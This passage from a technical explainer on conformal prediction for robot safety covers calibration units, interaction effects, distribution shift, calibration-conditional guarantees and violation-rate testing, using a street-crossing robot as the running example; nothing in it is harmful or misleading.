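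Engineers can detect this failure by comparing coverage on recorded action sequences with coverage on the plans that the robot chose and carried out. The calibration data alone does not reveal it. If a simulator can replay a scene and the planner generates its candidate plans without using the margin, engineers can score the scene by the largest error among all the candidates. Otherwise they can calibrate on runs of the complete planner, but then the margin affects which plans the planner chooses, and those plans affect the margin. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing. In their example, the control input does not affect the error, so the margin did not depend on the chosen plans and repeated calibration was unnecessary.

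### Between the sampling times

Coverage at the 60 recorded steps does not exclude a collision between two of them. Suppose the robot and the pedestrian each move at up to 1.5 m/s, so the distance between them changes by at most 3 m/s. If they are at least m metres apart at two steps half a second apart, they could come as close as

m − 3 × 0.5/2 = m − 0.75

in between. To keep 0.5 m at all times, the robot needs 1.25 m at the sampling times. With steps of a tenth of a second, 0.65 m is enough. The crossing then has 300 steps, which leaves the minimum for a single trajectory score at 19 recordings but raises the minimum for the union bound from 1,199 to 5,999.

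Kim and colleagues' guarantee also holds only at the ends of action blocks, which last 0.2 seconds each. At the top commanded speed of 1.5 m/s, the vehicle can travel 0.3 m during one block.

Jahanshahi and Chen close this gap for a robot that estimates its own state from noisy measurements. They calibrate the largest estimation error at the sampling times, which gives a radius q. They then assume that an error of size e grows at a rate of at most Le + w, where L and w are constants. A time h after a sample, the error is at most

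q·e^(Lh) + (w/L)(e^(Lh) − 1),

where the e in e^(Lh) is the base of the natural logarithm. In their simulation, q was 0.074 with samples every 0.02 seconds. They used L = 0 and w = 0.0146, which adds only 0.0003. These constants look too small, because the simulated disturbance alone can change the velocity error at a rate of 0.1. Constants that fit the noise and disturbance they describe, about 2.24 and 0.32, would raise the radius to 0.084. That is still a modest correction. With half-second steps it would be 0.52, seven times the calibrated radius.

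This failure appears in a log as a contact during a crossing where no recorded step has a miss or a violation. Engineers can look for it by replaying a sample of crossings at a finer time resolution.

### When the robot changes how people move

Pedestrians react to robots. Suppose the engineers record crossings in which a cautious robot stays far from everyone. People walk straight on, so the prediction errors are small, and so is the radius. With the small radius, the robot passes closer, people step aside, and the errors become larger than any in the recordings. New recordings would give a larger radius, which would change the robot's path and therefore the pedestrians' behaviour again. The recorded crossings and the next one are no longer exchangeable, because the robot followed different plans in them.

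Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by adding a margin for every change of plan. They work in rounds, each of which repeats one plan many times. (They call a round an "episode".)

1. Start with a radius that is known to be safe for the first plan.
2. Carry out the plan n times. Score each run by its largest prediction error, and take a high quantile q of the scores.
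3. Choose a new radius r′, together with the plan it leads to, such that r′ ≥ q + β × (largest change in the controls).
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new plan.

The constant β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the robot's controls. If the pedestrian's intentions stay the same, switching to the new plan can increase the error by at most β times the change in controls. The margin therefore covers the largest shift the new plan can cause. This is adversarially robust conformal prediction, a method for data that an adversary may have perturbed by a limited amount.

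The new plan depends on r′, and r′ depends on the new plan. The engineers can search for the smallest r′ that satisfies the inequality. They can also use a second constant, which limits how much the controls change for each metre of radius. The product of the two constants is κ. If q is no larger than the current radius r, the new radius is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, this gives a new radius of 1.2 m. If q stays the same, the next radius is 0.93 m. Naive recalibration would set the radius to 0.8 m immediately.

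The theorem applies to each round. With a chosen confidence over the runs of the previous round, the new plan keeps a complete run safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires the following:

- The motion of the robot and the pedestrians is Lipschitz continuous, with known constants.
- The starting radius is valid for the first plan.
- The planning problem has a solution at the new radius.
- Each plan is a fixed sequence of controls, so the robot does not react to what it sees on the way.

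The last condition rules out a robot that replans during the crossing. The method also needs at least 600 runs per round for δ = 0.05 and 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one bad calibration grows with the number of rounds.

#### Results against simpler calibration

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. The target was 90%, and each round had 1,000 runs.

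| Method | Radius | Coverage of whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate and add a margin for the change of plan | falls to about 0.78 | at the target throughout |
| Recalibrate without the margin | follows the latest quantile | near zero in early rounds, then recovers |
| Calibrate once | about 0.54 | near zero |

Recalibrating without the margin failed at first because the starting radius was very large. The car kept its distance, so the pedestrian hardly reacted, and the resulting quantile was too small for the next plan. Once the radius stopped changing, the calibration data came from nearly the same plan as the next run, and coverage recovered. The methods that calibrated once had lower planning costs but no valid guarantee. Their misses did not necessarily mean collisions, since the simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car.

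In the other experiment, a quadcopter flew among five others. With κ = 0.6, the radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one round and about 1.02 m after five, while whole-trajectory coverage stayed above 90%. The simpler methods also avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among similar aircraft, so they behaved much the same when the plan changed. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that the margin is necessary.

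Its calibration also does not support the stated joint guarantee. The method computed a separate 90% quantile for each of the five neighbours and used the largest. This covers each neighbour with probability 90%, but the union bound then guarantees only 50% coverage for all five together. Scoring each run by its largest error over all neighbours would fix this.

The constants are the method's main weakness over a long crossing. When a region blocks the robot's way, enlarging it by a metre must move the robot by at least a metre. If the pedestrian's next position shifts by s metres for each metre the robot moves, and the effects of that shift don't fade over time, the formula for β gives κ ≥ T × s. Over 60 steps, κ then stays below 1 only if s is less than 1.7 cm per metre.

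In the car simulation, s reaches 7.6 cm at the minimum permitted distance, so κ would be at least 3.8 over its 50 steps. With κ that large, each round would close only about a fifth of the gap between r and q, though shrinking the radius would still be safe. But the radius settled within about three rounds, so the experiment presumably used constants estimated from data, which the paper allows. The guarantee then depends on those estimates not being too low.

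Engineers can detect interaction by comparing prediction errors before and after a change to the planner. If the errors grow while the predictor and the street stay the same, people are reacting to the robot.

### When the surroundings change

The distribution can also shift for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as rain or a new school nearby. ACI adapts to such shifts but controls only the long-run average miscoverage rate. Robust conformal prediction keeps a probabilistic guarantee for the whole episode if engineers can bound the size of the shift in advance.

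Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, adjust conformal prediction for distribution shift in monitors that predict the robustness score of a temporal-logic requirement. They assume that the new distribution lies within a distance ε of the recorded one. If a radius covers a share β of the recorded scores, g(β) is its lowest possible coverage under any distribution within that distance. The method raises β until g(β) reaches 1 − δ, with a small correction for the finite number of recordings.

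The calculation is simplest for the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A miss can then be at most ε more likely than before, so g(β) = β − ε. Engineers who want a failure probability of δ calibrate at δ − ε.

These results are for 1,000 recorded crossings and δ = 0.05. The radii assume that each crossing's worst error has an exponential tail, with a 95% radius of 0.40 m.

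| Allowed shift ε | Calibrate at | Score selected | Radius | Fewest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 951st | 0.40 m | 19 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 971st | 0.47 m | 33 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 991st | 0.61 m | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0 | none | infinite | – |

No method can give a finite radius in the last row, because a shift of 0.05 allows 5% of crossings to be replaced by others with arbitrarily large errors. If all the recordings are from dry days and one new crossing in ten takes place in rain, the shift can be as large as 0.10. Calibrating each step separately requires an even smaller shift, below δ/T, which is 0.0008 for the street crossing.

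#### Monitors under a shift

The experiments with monitors all used a failure probability of 0.20. The drone experiment comes from the later paper by Zhao and colleagues.

| System | Change after calibration | Estimated shift | Level left for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | standard deviation of the noise rises from 3 to 3.5 | 0.142 | 0.058 |
| Robot arm, direct method | box starts 1 cm further along two axes | 0.051 | 0.149 |
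| Robot arm, indirect methods | same | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| Drone in a swarm | reference speed falls from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 | 0.028 |

The corrected direct method reached its 80% target for the F-16, and its coverage for the drone was centred above 80%. The indirect methods stayed above the target on the robot arm. But the changes were small, and a speed reduction of less than 2% used most of the drone's allowance. None of the four shifts would leave a finite bound at δ = 0.05.

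#### How large the shift is

To validate the method, Zhao and colleagues estimated the shifts from samples of both distributions, using 800 trajectories from each for the robot arm. They suggest that in practice engineers treat ε as a tuning parameter, as in robust control. But neither a tuning parameter nor an estimate that may be too low justifies a stated probability. Someone with 800 trajectories from the new conditions wouldn't need the correction anyway, since 19 are enough to calibrate directly at δ = 0.05.

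Sometimes the shift can be calculated from the design of the system, without new data. In the robot-arm experiment, the box started at a random point in a square with sides of 20 cm, which was then moved by 1 cm along each axis. The old and new squares overlap by 0.95², or about 90%. If the arm behaves as before for any given starting point, the shift in the trajectories is therefore about 0.098. The shift in the scores cannot be larger than this, and both estimates for the arm are smaller.

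Statistical tests can detect a large shift but are poor at ruling out a small one. Liang and colleagues measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the recorded errors and a first batch of new ones. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the planner switches to an adaptive rule. With 1,000 recorded crossings and 20 new ones, the gap would have to reach about 0.3, six times the entire failure budget for the crossing, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

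#### Generating calibration data for new conditions

The closer the calibration data are to the new conditions, the smaller the correction needed. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates calibration data to suit the conditions. It assumes that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment changes. A diffusion model, which learns to produce random samples like its training data, generates prediction errors for the observed value. The planner calibrates on these errors and adds a correction for the remaining difference between them and real errors.

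Their experiments measure this difference by the ∞-Wasserstein distance. If it is at most r, scores from the two distributions can be paired so that each pair differs by at most r. Adding r to the calibrated threshold then keeps the guarantee valid. Unlike a correction based on total variation, this one can handle a shift of any size by enlarging the regions, but it can't handle rare crossings with unlimited errors.

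They tested the planner in the ORCA crowd simulator with two moving obstacles in ten environments. Five had supplied the training data for the diffusion model and five were new. The target was 90%.

| Calibration | Single plan made at the start | Replanning at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recordings | frequent violations | fewer violations, even where coverage was poor |
| Generated data, no correction | some violations | fewer violations, even where coverage was poor |
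| Generated data with correction | almost none | almost none |

Only the corrected versions kept coverage at the target in all ten environments. With replanning, much of the loss of coverage would not have shown up in the collision record alone. Each planning step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 samples, but a simulation step lasted only an eighth of a second.

The correction still requires knowing r. Rahaman and colleagues suggest estimating it from a few trajectories recorded in the new conditions. If there are none, they pool data from the most similar known conditions, which assumes that errors change smoothly between conditions. They also derive a bound from the diffusion model's measured error, but it limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, a kind of average that can be small even if a few errors differ greatly. The bound therefore does not limit the largest difference, which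 is what their experiments correct for.

Their theorem again assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step and that the environment is independent of the robot. They leave shifts caused by the robot's behaviour to future work.

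## What the stated probability averages over, and why it never reaches zero

Suppose the engineers have met every condition so far. They gave each crossing a single score, the 1,000 recordings are exchangeable with the next crossing, the planner always finds a path, and pedestrians ignore the robot. The next crossing is then free of misses with probability at least 95%. That probability is still an average over good and bad calibration sets and over easy and hard pedestrians. It also covers only one crossing, and the robot will make thousands.

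### The luck of the calibration set

If 100 teams each recorded 1,000 crossings on the same street, they would get 100 different radii, and some would be too small. Each team would then use its own radius for as long as its robot was in service.

How much the radii differ in quality follows from the ranks alone. Let the coverage of a radius be the share of all future crossings that stay within it, and suppose that the crossings are independent and their scores continuous. Replace each calibration score by the probability that a new crossing scores lower. These K numbers are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage of C is the p-th smallest of them. It lies below a value c exactly when at least p of the K numbers do, so

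P(coverage < c) = P(at least p successes in K trials, each with probability c).

This is the beta distribution with parameters p and K + 1 − p. For the street crossing it is Beta(951, 50), which has a mean of 0.950 and a standard deviation of about 0.007. If scores can tie, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the beta distribution is a lower bound on the coverage.

| Recorded crossings | Score selected | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Sets with coverage below 95% | One set in 20 covers less than |
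|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th | 95.0% | 4.8 points | 38% | 85.4% |
| 50 | 49th | 96.1% | 2.7 points | 28% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 951st | 95.0% | 0.7 points | 48% | 93.8% |

With 1,000 crossings, nearly half of calibration sets give true coverage below 95%, but seldom by much. With 50, rounding up to the 49th score raises the average coverage, so fewer sets fall short, but those that do tend to miss by more. With 19, the fewest crossings that give a finite radius, true coverage could plausibly be 86%.

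*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* gives a table of sample sizes computed from this distribution. Engineers need 1,806 recordings for coverage to be within one percentage point of 95% with probability 95%, and 7,278 for it to be within half a point.

In an experiment, measured coverage converges to the average over calibration sets if researchers draw a new set for every test crossing, but to the coverage of one particular set if they calibrate once and test on many crossings. A result of 94% from a single calibration set of 1,000 recordings is therefore compatible with a correct method, even if the test included a very large number of crossings.

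### Correcting for a bad set

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) objects to the use of conformal prediction in robotics because its guarantee is an average over data sets. Farid and colleagues trained failure monitors using PAC-Bayes theory, which gives a bound on a learned predictor's average error that holds with high probability over the draw of the training data. They compared the two kinds of guarantee on a toy problem with a permitted error of 0.05. The conformal monitors met the limit on average, but many of the individual monitors, each built from a different data set, did not. A designer with only one data set cannot know whether their monitor meets the limit. Farid and colleagues added that reducing the share of bad monitors is "non-trivial" in conformal prediction.

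The objection is right about the standard guarantee, but for split conformal prediction the remedy was already known and is easy to apply. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that engineers only need to select a higher score. Let β be the probability they accept of drawing a bad calibration set. If they calibrate at level

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K))

instead of 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − β they get a set whose coverage is at least 1 − δ. This is a calibration-conditional guarantee. For β = 0.01 and 1,000 crossings, the addition is 0.048, and the selected score moves from the 951st to the 999th.

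Only two of the 1,000 recorded crossings may then reach or exceed the radius, which is far stricter than necessary. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages that doesn't account for how small δ is, and Vovk calls it "somewhat crude". He also gives a tighter version for small δ and an exact one based on the binomial formula above. The exact rule selects the lowest rank p for which P(coverage < 1 − δ) is at most β. The typical radii below assume that each crossing's worst error has an exponential tail, with a 95% radius of 0.40 m.

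| Correction, with β = 0.01 | Score selected | Average miss rate | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 951st | 5.0% | 0.40 m |
| Exact binomial | 966th | 3.5% | 0.45 m |
| Tighter formula for small δ | 982nd | 1.9% | 0.53 m |
| Hoeffding | 999th | 0.2% | 0.83 m |

Protecting against a bad calibration set adds five centimetres to the radius with the exact rule and 43 with the simplest one. The exact rule also needs less data, giving a finite radius from 90 crossings where the Hoeffding formula needs 961. Ninety are enough because the probability that the largest of 90 scores covers less than 95% is 0.95^90, just under 1%.

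Farid and colleagues credit conformal prediction with better sample efficiency because its error shrinks as 1/K, while the error of PAC-Bayes bounds shrinks as 1/√K. Most of that advantage disappears when both guarantees must hold with high probability over the data, because the correction this requires for conformal prediction also shrinks as 1/√K. The corrected guarantee also requires independent recordings, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeable recordings.

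### Easy and hard pedestrians

Even with a perfect calibration set, the stated probability is an average over crossings. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a street at night where 90% of the pedestrians are sober and predictable and 10% are intoxicated. A method can reach 90% coverage there by covering all the sober pedestrians and none of the intoxicated ones, which makes it useless for the people who most need the margin.

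As with cleared crossings, the miss rate can be as high as δ/q in a group that makes up a share q of all crossings. At δ = 0.05, the overall 95% guarantee implies coverage of at least 90% for a group that makes up half of all crossings, 75% for one that makes up a fifth and 50% for one that makes up a tenth, but it guarantees no coverage for a group that makes up 5% or less.

Real gaps are usually smaller than these limits. Suppose the worst error in a crossing has an exponential tail for both groups, but is three times as large for drunk pedestrians. If sober pedestrians alone would need a radius of 0.40 m for 95% coverage, the calibrated radius for the mixture is 0.50 m, which covers 97.6% of sober crossings and 71% of drunk ones.

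A guarantee that held in every possible situation would solve this, but no useful one exists without further assumptions. Building on Lei and Wasserman, Vovk proves that a method promising 95% coverage in every situation, whatever the data's distribution, would have to give an infinite region at least 95% of the time. The result does not apply to situations that recur exactly, such as a red light.

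This is because recordings provide almost no information about a situation that never repeats. Suppose the robot measures walking speed precisely, and the next pedestrian walks at 1.372 m/s. None of the 1,000 recorded people walked at exactly that speed. People might behave erratically between 1.371 and 1.373 m/s, and the recordings would almost certainly look the same. A method that guarantees coverage for each speed separately has to allow for that possibility, which requires an infinite region.

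#### Guarantees for groups

Engineers can get a guarantee for each group they name in advance by comparing each new case only with recorded cases in the same category, as Vovk does. In the example, with 900 sober and 100 drunk crossings on record, the engineers would take the 856th smallest score for the first group and the 96th smallest for the second. The radii would be about 0.40 m and 1.20 m, and each group would have its own 95% guarantee.

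Each group needs at least 19 recordings, which limits the number of groups. If the engineers distinguish crossings by five yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness and the presence of a child, there are 32 combinations with an average of 31 crossings each. A sixth feature would reduce the average to less than 16, which is below the minimum.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow groups to overlap. "Rain" and "child" can then be two groups that share some crossings, and the method guarantees coverage for each, although not for children in the rain unless the engineers name that group too. Instead of one threshold, it fits a threshold that depends on the groups a crossing belongs to. In the basic version, coverage within a group exceeds the target by at most

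(number of groups)/((K + 1) × share of the group).

For a group that makes up a tenth of the crossings, this is 2 percentage points with two groups and 10 points with ten groups, so with ten groups the bound no longer rules out regions much larger than necessary. A randomised version achieves exactly the target coverage in every group.

*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* approximates coverage in each situation instead of naming groups. It takes a weighted quantile of recorded errors, giving more weight to those that occurred in conditions similar to the present ones. The joint version does this with one score for the whole forecast. Its error bounds assume a stationary series and conditions whose effects vary smoothly, and these assumptions let it avoid the impossibility result. Similar recordings become scarce when there are many conditions to match, so the paper suggests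 weighting by a few important ones.

All these methods require the robot to identify which situation it is in. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a vehicle can detect how a pedestrian moves but not whether he has been drinking, which is why CAFHT adapts to his movements instead. If the engineers labelled the groups in the recordings afterwards but the robot cannot tell them apart, it can use the larger of the two groups' radii for everyone. That guarantees 95% coverage for both groups, but the robot then keeps a 1.20 m margin from people who need only 0.40 m.

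#### Monitors that miss the rare cases

Averaging can hide even more in a failure monitor. In a toy problem from Farid and colleagues, the monitor receives only one of two numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if their sum is at least 1. This happens in 12.5% of cases. The monitor with the lowest overall error never predicts a failure, yet it is right 87.5% of the time. Farid and colleagues therefore bound the error separately for episodes that fail and episodes that succeed.

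*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) does the same with conformal prediction. A person watches the robot and stops any run that looks unsafe. The method stores the states where the person stopped it and raises an alarm when a new state is close enough to one of them. It calibrates only on unsafe runs, so the miss rate ε is a share of unsafe runs, not of all runs. The probability that a run becomes unsafe without an alarm is therefore at most ε times the share of runs that become unsafe.

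A simulated quadcopter crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights. For this quadcopter, 25 unsafe flights were enough for ε = 0.2, which limits unannounced crashes to about 10% of flights. None of 50 test flights with the warning system ended in a collision. Over 1,000 calibrations with 30 unsafe samples each, the actual coverage again varied between data sets, but it varied less with 60 and 120 samples.

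### From one crossing to a thousand

At δ = 0.05, a robot that makes 1,000 crossings can expect up to 50 with a miss, and so up to 50 with a violation. The chance of no misses is about 60% over ten crossings and below 1% over 100.

The risk of a miss compounds across crossings as it does across separately calibrated steps within a crossing. Overlap between misses reduces the compounding less across crossings, because different crossings involve different people.

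The crossings do share a calibration set, so if the radius is too small, it is too small for all of them. This makes the total number of bad crossings harder to predict. If the miss rate were known to be exactly 5%, the number of bad crossings in 1,000 would lie between about 37 and 64 in 95% of cases. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* gives the exact distribution when one calibration set is used for a whole batch. With 1,000 calibration recordings, the range is about 32 to 70.

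Suppose the operator wants a 95% chance that none of the 1,000 crossings has a miss. By the union bound, each crossing may have a miss probability of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and the formula K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ then asks for 19,999 recorded crossings. The exact calculation is slightly kinder. Let the radius come from the largest of K recorded scores. All m new crossings stay within it exactly when the largest of the K + m scores is a recorded one, and every position is equally likely, so

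P(no miss in m crossings) = K/(K + m).

For m = 1,000, this reaches 0.95 at K = 19,000. The operator would get the same result by treating each batch of 1,000 crossings as one long episode and recording 19 batches. In general, a 95% claim for a whole deployment requires 19 recorded crossings for each one the robot will make.

Even if the engineers use the largest score from their 1,000 recordings as the radius, a 95% claim can therefore cover at most 52 further crossings. The chance that the next 1,000 crossings all stay within that radius is one half.

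More recordings also make the regions larger. With the exponential tail, the radius from 19,000 crossings would typically be about 1.3 m instead of 0.40 m. If the probability of an error larger than r falls as 1/r², the radius would be about 12 m, which is wider than many streets.

### The floor set by the number of recordings

The failure probability can't reach zero, for a related reason. Its single-step lower limit of 1/(K + 1) also applies to whole crossings and to the method of Feldman and colleagues. Certifying one miss in a million crossings would take 999,999 recordings, or 347 days of continuous crossing at 30 seconds each. If the engineers also want 99% confidence that their calibration set is not a bad one, they need 4.6 million recordings, which would take more than four years.

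Calibrating only on the unsafe crossings does not lower this floor. If 20 of the 1,000 recorded crossings became unsafe, the smallest miss rate that can be guaranteed among unsafe crossings is 1/21. Multiplying this by the 2% of crossings that become unsafe gives about 0.001, or roughly 1/(K + 1).

No method can get below the floor with the same data without making assumptions. If one crossing in a million goes wrong, 1,000 recordings will contain no failures 99.9% of the time, and they will then look just like recordings from a street where crossings never go wrong. Engineers can get below the floor by assuming a shape for the tail of the errors, but the result then depends mostly on that assumption. An exponential tail and a 1/r² tail with the same 95% radius of 0.40 m give radii of 1.8 m and 89 m, respectively, for one miss in a million.

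### Covering most behaviour and covering all of it

A region that contains 95% of trajectories can still leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 turns round and runs back towards the kerb. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 recorded crossings contains such a turn. The regions will exclude this behaviour, and the guarantee will still be correct.

The reachable set would include her, since it contains every state the system can get to from its possible starting states. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) examine what it takes to recover this set from sampled trajectories. They measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of one set to the nearest point of the other. An estimate that omits only a tiny share of the probability can still be far off by this measure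 if the omitted states lie far from the rest. They count conformal sets among the estimates with this weakness.

A coverage guarantee becomes a geometric one under three conditions.

- The set of starting states has no thin spikes or cusps.
- The motion of the system is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, so that two nearby starting states can end up at most e^(LT) times as far apart after time T.
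- The samples reach every part of the starting set with at least a minimum density.

The last condition excludes the woman with the keys by assumption, unless the engineers deliberately sample people who turn back.

Even then, the number of samples grows very quickly. To locate the reachable set to within a distance r, Liu and colleagues prove that every method based on independent samples needs, for some systems, at least

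e^(nLT) × (R/r)^n × ln(1/(2δ))/2^(n+1)

trajectories. Here n is the number of state variables, R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and δ is the allowed probability of a larger error. Take an accuracy of a tenth of R, a stretching factor e^(LT) of 2.7 and δ = 0.05. Four variables, such as one pedestrian's position and velocity in the plane, then require about 39,000 trajectories. Eight variables, enough for two pedestrians, require 1.3 billion.

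Simulated robot arms showed a similar trend. The error rates Liu and colleagues measured imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and about 65 times as many with eight. Choosing the starting states to seek out extreme outcomes reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

Conformal prediction avoids this explosion because its guarantee is weaker. Nineteen recordings are enough for a finite 95% region, however many state variables there are, because the region does not have to contain the rarest behaviour or indicate where it lies.

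### What "never" would require

A proof that a violation cannot happen must cover all possible behaviour, not just a sample of it. The classical tools are Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a collision is avoidable, and set propagation, which carries a set of states forward in time. Both scale poorly with the number of state variables and need an explicit limit on every uncertain quantity, such as the largest motor error or the smallest gap between obstacles. Farid and colleagues note that such limits are often unrealistic for real environments.

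For the street crossing, the engineers might assume that nobody moves faster than 3 m/s and that the sensors detect everyone. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s that brakes evenly to a stop in one second covers 0.75 m, while a pedestrian can come 3 m closer. Ignoring reaction time, the robot has to start braking when anyone is within

3 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 4.25 m

to have 0.5 m left when it stops. The conformal planner needs 0.9 m from the predicted position. On a busy street, a robot that brakes at 4.25 m may never leave the kerb.

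The safety property has to change as well. A pedestrian can still walk up to a stopped robot, so no controller can guarantee a distance of 0.5 m at all times. The engineers can instead prove that the robot is never moving when somebody is within 0.5 m of it.

This "never" holds only if the assumptions hold, including the speed limit, which a cyclist at 6 m/s would exceed. Recordings cannot establish that limit. If the fastest of 1,000 recorded pedestrians moved at 2.4 m/s, the next one exceeds that speed with a probability of up to 1 in 1,001. Something has to physically enforce the limit, such as a barrier that keeps cyclists out.

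## Checking a published claim of episode safety

Papers on safe planning rarely put everything that a claim about an episode depends on in one place. The quantifier is in the theorem, the calibration unit is in a paragraph about data, and the assumptions about the controller are often in a remark. A reviewer can check them in this order.

1. Find the theorem and write out where "for all t" stands. The title and abstract are not enough. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* has "Multi-Step Coverage Guarantees" in its full title but covers only a long-run share of planning windows, and Dixit and colleagues' theorem is weaker than the problem they pose.
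2. Identify the calibration unit, which is whatever contributed one number to the sorted list: a step, a window, a trajectory or a specification score.
3. Count the units and compare them with the horizon. At δ = 0.05, a joint claim over T steps takes 19 trajectories with one score each, or 20T − 1 if each step has its own radius. T has to be the length of the run, not of one plan.
4. Check whether the theorem bounds a miss, a violation or a fraction of steps. The theorem in *When World Models Lie* bounds only the fraction of steps with a miss.
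5. List what the theorem assumes about the controller. Usually it must always find a plan, leave the predicted quantities unaffected and behave as it did during calibration. *ENCP* acknowledges that its coverage result does not apply once an operator steps in to help the robot, because the operator's action changes what the robot sees next.
6. Compare the theorem with the results table. The theorem in *ENCP* covers every step of a route, but the main tables report the average share of covered steps. In buildings that the robot had never seen, that average met every target, while coverage of whole routes met it in only one of the six combinations of robot policy and data set.

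If the paper leaves one of these points open, the reviewer should assume the weaker reading.

### One robot, two calibration units

The choice of calibration unit can determine whether a robot is usable. *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people pushing a T-shaped block in a simulator. Its predictor forecasts how nine landmarks on the block will move during the next eight commands. The robot then commits to the longest run of commands whose error bounds stay within 32 pixels.

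Two versions used the same forecasts and the same failure probability of 0.10. One ranked 877 windows of eight commands as if they were separate data points. The other ranked 60 episodes by their worst error.

| Rule | Commands released, on average | Test episodes with a violation | Test episodes without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always release all eight | 8.00 | 47 of 60 | – |
| Calibrate on windows | 6.92 | 29 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
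| Calibrate on episodes | 4.03 | 4 of 60 | 51 of 60 |

A violation here is an error above 32 pixels on a command that the rule released. With episode calibration, nine episodes contained a miss, but only four contained a violation. In the other five, every miss either involved a command that the rule withheld or had an error within the 32-pixel tolerance.

These tests replayed recorded commands, but a working controller replans and reaches situations that are not in the recordings, so Li and colleagues also ran policies in the simulator. Recalibrating one policy on separate runs reduced the number of episodes with a violation from 15 to 2 out of 60, but the robot had to call the policy almost twice as often. They conclude that every new execution rule needs its own closed-loop test.

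A violation count should also come with a measure of usefulness. The episode-calibrated rule had no violations on physical pushes with a 1 mm tolerance because it never released a command.

### Four measures from one test

Papers report coverage in at least three ways, and some also report violations:

- Mean per-step coverage is the share of all tested steps without a miss.
- Worst-step coverage is the share of episodes without a miss at the step where that share is lowest.
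- Trajectory-level coverage is the share of episodes without a miss at any step.
- The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the safety property fails at least once.

Suppose the engineers test their robot on ten new crossings and get these (invented) results.

| Crossing | Steps with a miss | Number of misses | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | none | 0 | no |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | no |
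| 6 | 12–13 | 2 | no |
| 7 | 40–42 | 3 | no |
| 8 | 11–14 | 4 | no |
| 9 | 31–38 | 8 | no |
| 10 | 12–23 | 12 | yes |

The ten crossings contain 30 misses in 600 steps, so mean per-step coverage is 95%. Four crossings have a miss at step 12, when the pedestrian leaves the kerb, so worst-step coverage is 60%. Trajectory-level coverage is 40%, and the violation rate is 10%. A paper could truthfully report any of these numbers for the same robot.

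In any test, trajectory-level coverage is at most worst-step coverage, so a paper that reports only worst-step coverage still gives an upper limit on trajectory-level coverage.

The measured coverage at the worst step can be low even when the calibration worked, because it is the minimum of many noisy estimates. With 100 test crossings, 60 steps and a true coverage of 95% at each step, it would typically be about 90% if misses at different steps were independent.

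### What a number of test episodes can show

The violation rate in a test is only an estimate. If a robot violates its requirement with probability p in each of n independent episodes, it completes all of them without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this is still at least 5% solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the 95% upper confidence bound after a test without violations. With v violations, the bound is the largest p for which the chance of v or fewer is at least 5%. Statisticians call it the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

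| Test episodes | No violation | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |

To support a violation rate of at most 5%, a team needs 59 episodes without a violation, 93 with one or 124 with two.

The team has to fix the number of episodes in advance. If it restarts the count after each violation and stops after 59 clean runs in a row, almost any robot will pass eventually. The team also cannot count steps instead of episodes, because 60 steps of one crossing give little information about the next pedestrian.

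Many papers give a two-sided interval instead. Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a common approximation, and get 2.6% to 15.9% for four violations in 60 episodes. The measured rate is 6.7%, but the interval extends above their target of 10%, so the test does not show that the true rate is below the target.

Unlike the coverage theorems, a closed-loop test counts violations directly and applies to the particular calibration set the robot uses. It requires only that the test episodes are independent and resemble future ones.

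### Predicting a radio channel

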